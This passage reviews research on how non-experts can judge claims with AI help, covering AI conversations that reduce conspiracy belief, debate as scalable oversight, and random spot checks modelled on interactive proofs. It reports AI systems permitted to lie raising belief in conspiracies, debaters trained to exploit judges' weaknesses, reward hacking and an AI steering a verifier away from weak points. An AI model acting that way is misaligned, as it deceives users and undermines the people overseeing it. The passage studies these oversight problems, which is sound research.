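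Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misinforming videos at 2.2 on a credibility index before an internet search and 1.9 afterwards. Reliable information about the pandemic was plentiful, which may have helped, but the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues was also about COVID-19 and found the opposite. The lower ratings for false videos could also reflect general doubt.

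### Getting the facts from an AI system

An AI system can spare the reader this search by giving her the relevant facts. Earlier experiments had shown that a conversation with an AI system can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the AI system. The average rating before the conversation was above 80.

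| Condition | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **Study 1 (1,290 people, GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation, with facts and arguments | 10.9 |
| AI system told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI system told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI system would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI system told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
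| **Study 2 (903 people, GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

The only instruction that clearly weakened the persuasive effect was to avoid evidence and reasoning. A single message produced about 79% of the effect, so most of it doesn't depend on rapport or wearing people down. Trust in AI increased the effect slightly, but people with low trust still changed their minds considerably.

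The first study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points from the standard conversation, which is more than half of the effect, so other features may matter somewhat. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed sources and precise details, and the AI system used stories and appeals to feeling instead. It isn't clear which of these changes weakened the effect. Still, the results suggest that many believers lacked relevant facts and were willing to use them once they had them.

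Costello and colleagues also looked at actively open-minded thinking in data from an earlier experiment. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it lowered their belief by about 3.7 points more. This fits the idea that thinking and knowledge help each other, but the evidence is weak. Participants also filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so the outcome of the conversation could have affected their answers.

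A reader who learns from an AI system has to follow its argument and take its facts on trust. In one conversation, the AI system said that the American flag on the Moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. A reader who thinks the flag was waving in a wind, and that the landing was therefore filmed on Earth, can see at once that a rod would hold the flag out without wind, but she has to trust the AI system that there was one.

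An AI system can also make up facts. In the four experiments of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it and had permission to lie. The AI systems could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and they were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Jones and colleagues had found much the same among people who were unsure of their answers. Participants rated the AI systems that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than those that argued against them, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

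Instructing the AI systems to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such an instruction helps readers who can't recognize false claims, because it keeps many of those claims out of the conversation. But readers can't tell from the conversation whether the system has been given that instruction.

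True facts help mainly with the claims they are about. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI system, judged them again, and then judged new ones alone. The researchers had removed items that the AI system got wrong in testing.

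The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people had discussed. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, mostly because people missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, also fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, though this could be due to chance.

Everyone in the study used the AI system, so boredom or fatigue might explain the decline. The results don't establish that AI assistance makes people worse judges, but they also don't suggest that it taught a general skill. Knowing that a picture of one protest is fake doesn't help much with a picture of another. The benefit can last for the original claim, however. Costello and colleagues note that in their earlier work, people's belief in the conspiracy theory they had discussed was still lower two months later.

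### Hearing both sides

If one AI system invents a fact or leaves out an important one, a second could point this out. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less able judge decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one AI system, which is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

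Debate could help a novice with omissions, the part of an argument she is worst at judging. If a case for flecainide doesn't mention that the drug can trigger fatal heart rhythms, she can't notice the gap, but an opponent who knows about the risk has every reason to bring it up, and the novice can then consider it.

Whether debate works may depend on what the judge is missing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges in place of people. In some tasks, the judge lacked information because only the debaters could read the relevant article. In others, such as mathematics and logic problems, the judge saw the same question as the debaters but was less capable.

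Debate beat consultancy in every task, but this is a weak test because nobody contradicts a consultant who argues for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when only the debaters could see the article, but made little or no difference in most other tasks. The debaters could quote from the article, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. This gave the judge facts it could rely on, which a patient listening to two AI systems usually doesn't have.

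Later work has partly supported this distinction. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a study by Ethan Elasky and others (2026), debate without hidden information helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also describes experiments that used debate to train AI models. In one, training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, by Kenton and others, models trained through debate were less likely to chase high scores in unintended ways than models given standard training with AI feedback.

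Carro and colleagues tested debate on non-experts, using pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The statements in one pair differed on whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

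Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). Among participants who questioned a single AI consultant, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic with 58.4% accuracy, which was not reliably better than guessing.

The improvement after debate is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. With two statements to choose from, 53 out of 92 isn't reliably better than chance (p ≈ 0.18). The debate group also started at 41%, about ten points below the consultancy group, and people who were only guessing would have drifted towards 50% when they guessed again, without learning anything. If the consultancy figures represent 41 and then 39 correct answers from 80 people, Fisher's exact test on the two groups' final answers gives p ≈ 0.3.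 Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that no outside experts verified their statements.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) provides better evidence because its groups started at nearly the same level. People judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% to 70.1% correct after a debate and from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. However, many people already know something about COVID-19, which may have helped them recognize a debater's good points. Gains might be smaller on an unfamiliar subject.

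Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on the AI judges they tested. They suggest that it helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. This would make debate a reasonable tool for novices, who lack much information and often have few beliefs about the question.

It still leaves them with Goldman's problem if the debaters disagree about an esoteric fact. Suppose one AI system gives a drug's dose as 5 milligrams per kilogram and the other gives 0.5. The patient now knows which number to doubt, but neither debater can show her which is right by arguing. She can't judge by fluency either if the debaters are two copies of the same model. She needs a reference book or another source outside the debate that she has reason to trust.

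### Checking a few parts

Sometimes the reader can check the doubtful number herself, even if she can't follow the whole argument. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. They adapt the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The AI system is the prover, and the verifier is a person who doesn't need to know how the system reached its answer.

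In one example, a conference organizer receives a schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet J requirements, such as that no speaker appears in two rooms at once. If the organizer picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule that violates any requirement fails the check with probability at least 1/J. The AI system can't lower that minimum by arguing well, because it can't control or predict which requirement she picks.

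One check catches little if J is large. If she makes T checks, choosing at random from the full list each time, and makes no mistakes:

chance of catching a bad schedule ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/J)^T

The next table applies this to a schedule with 50 requirements. It also shows how much she gains by never checking the same requirement twice, and what happens if the schedule violates five requirements instead of one.

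| Checks | One violation, repeats allowed | One violation, no repeats | Five violations, repeats allowed | Five violations, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 25 | 40% | 50% | 93% | 97% |
| 50 | 64% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

To be 95% sure of catching a single violation, she needs 149 checks with repeats or 48 without them, so she might as well check the whole list. Random checks save a lot of work only if a bad schedule would probably have several violations, or if she can accept a fair chance of missing one.

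Some tasks allow much stronger checks. Suppose an AI system claims that one large matrix (a table of numbers) is the product of two others. In Freivalds' check, the verifier multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. If the claimed product has even one error, the results differ at least half the time. Five such checks miss a wrong answer at most about 3% of the time, however large the matrices are.

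Zhang and colleagues' theory also accounts for mistakes people make while checking. In their procedure, the verifier rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, accepts it once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if she runs out of time. Suppose the organizer misreads a sound entry as a conflict 1% of the time. She would then accept a perfect schedule about 61% of the time (0.99^50) if she required 50 checks, and only 22% of the time if she required 149. Each additional check makes her less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a good one, so too many checks would give her a strong response bias towards "false".

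Several small checks can be better than one big one, because comparing two entries in a schedule is easier than reading the whole schedule without losing track. Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of small checks can meet limits on both kinds of error when a single large check with the same total effort can't. This holds only if each small check is easier by enough to make up for getting less attention.

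The guarantees also depend on several assumptions. The claim has to be definitely true or false, and it can't change during the review. Somebody has to know the minimum chance that a check will expose a false claim and how often the verifier makes mistakes. The verifier may ask follow-up questions, but an AI system can use its answers to steer her away from a weak point, so a clearer explanation doesn't count as evidence. Her evidence has to come from checks, such as random ones, whose chance of exposing a false claim holds whatever the AI system tells her.

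A conference schedule satisfies these conditions fairly well, because its requirements form a complete list and a reader can check each one without specialist knowledge. Most technical arguments don't come with such a list. A reader could number the statements on a page of pharmacology and pick one at random, but she would have to look up the dose to check "5 milligrams per kilogram" and understand a body of research to check the claim that extra heartbeats cause sudden deaths.

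Evidence from people who checked steps separately is not very encouraging either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 report by William Saunders and others on experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, and so could miss errors that show only in context. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable.

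Checking the parts of an argument also can't reveal what it leaves out. A patient could have verified both premises of the argument for flecainide without learning that the drug could kill her.
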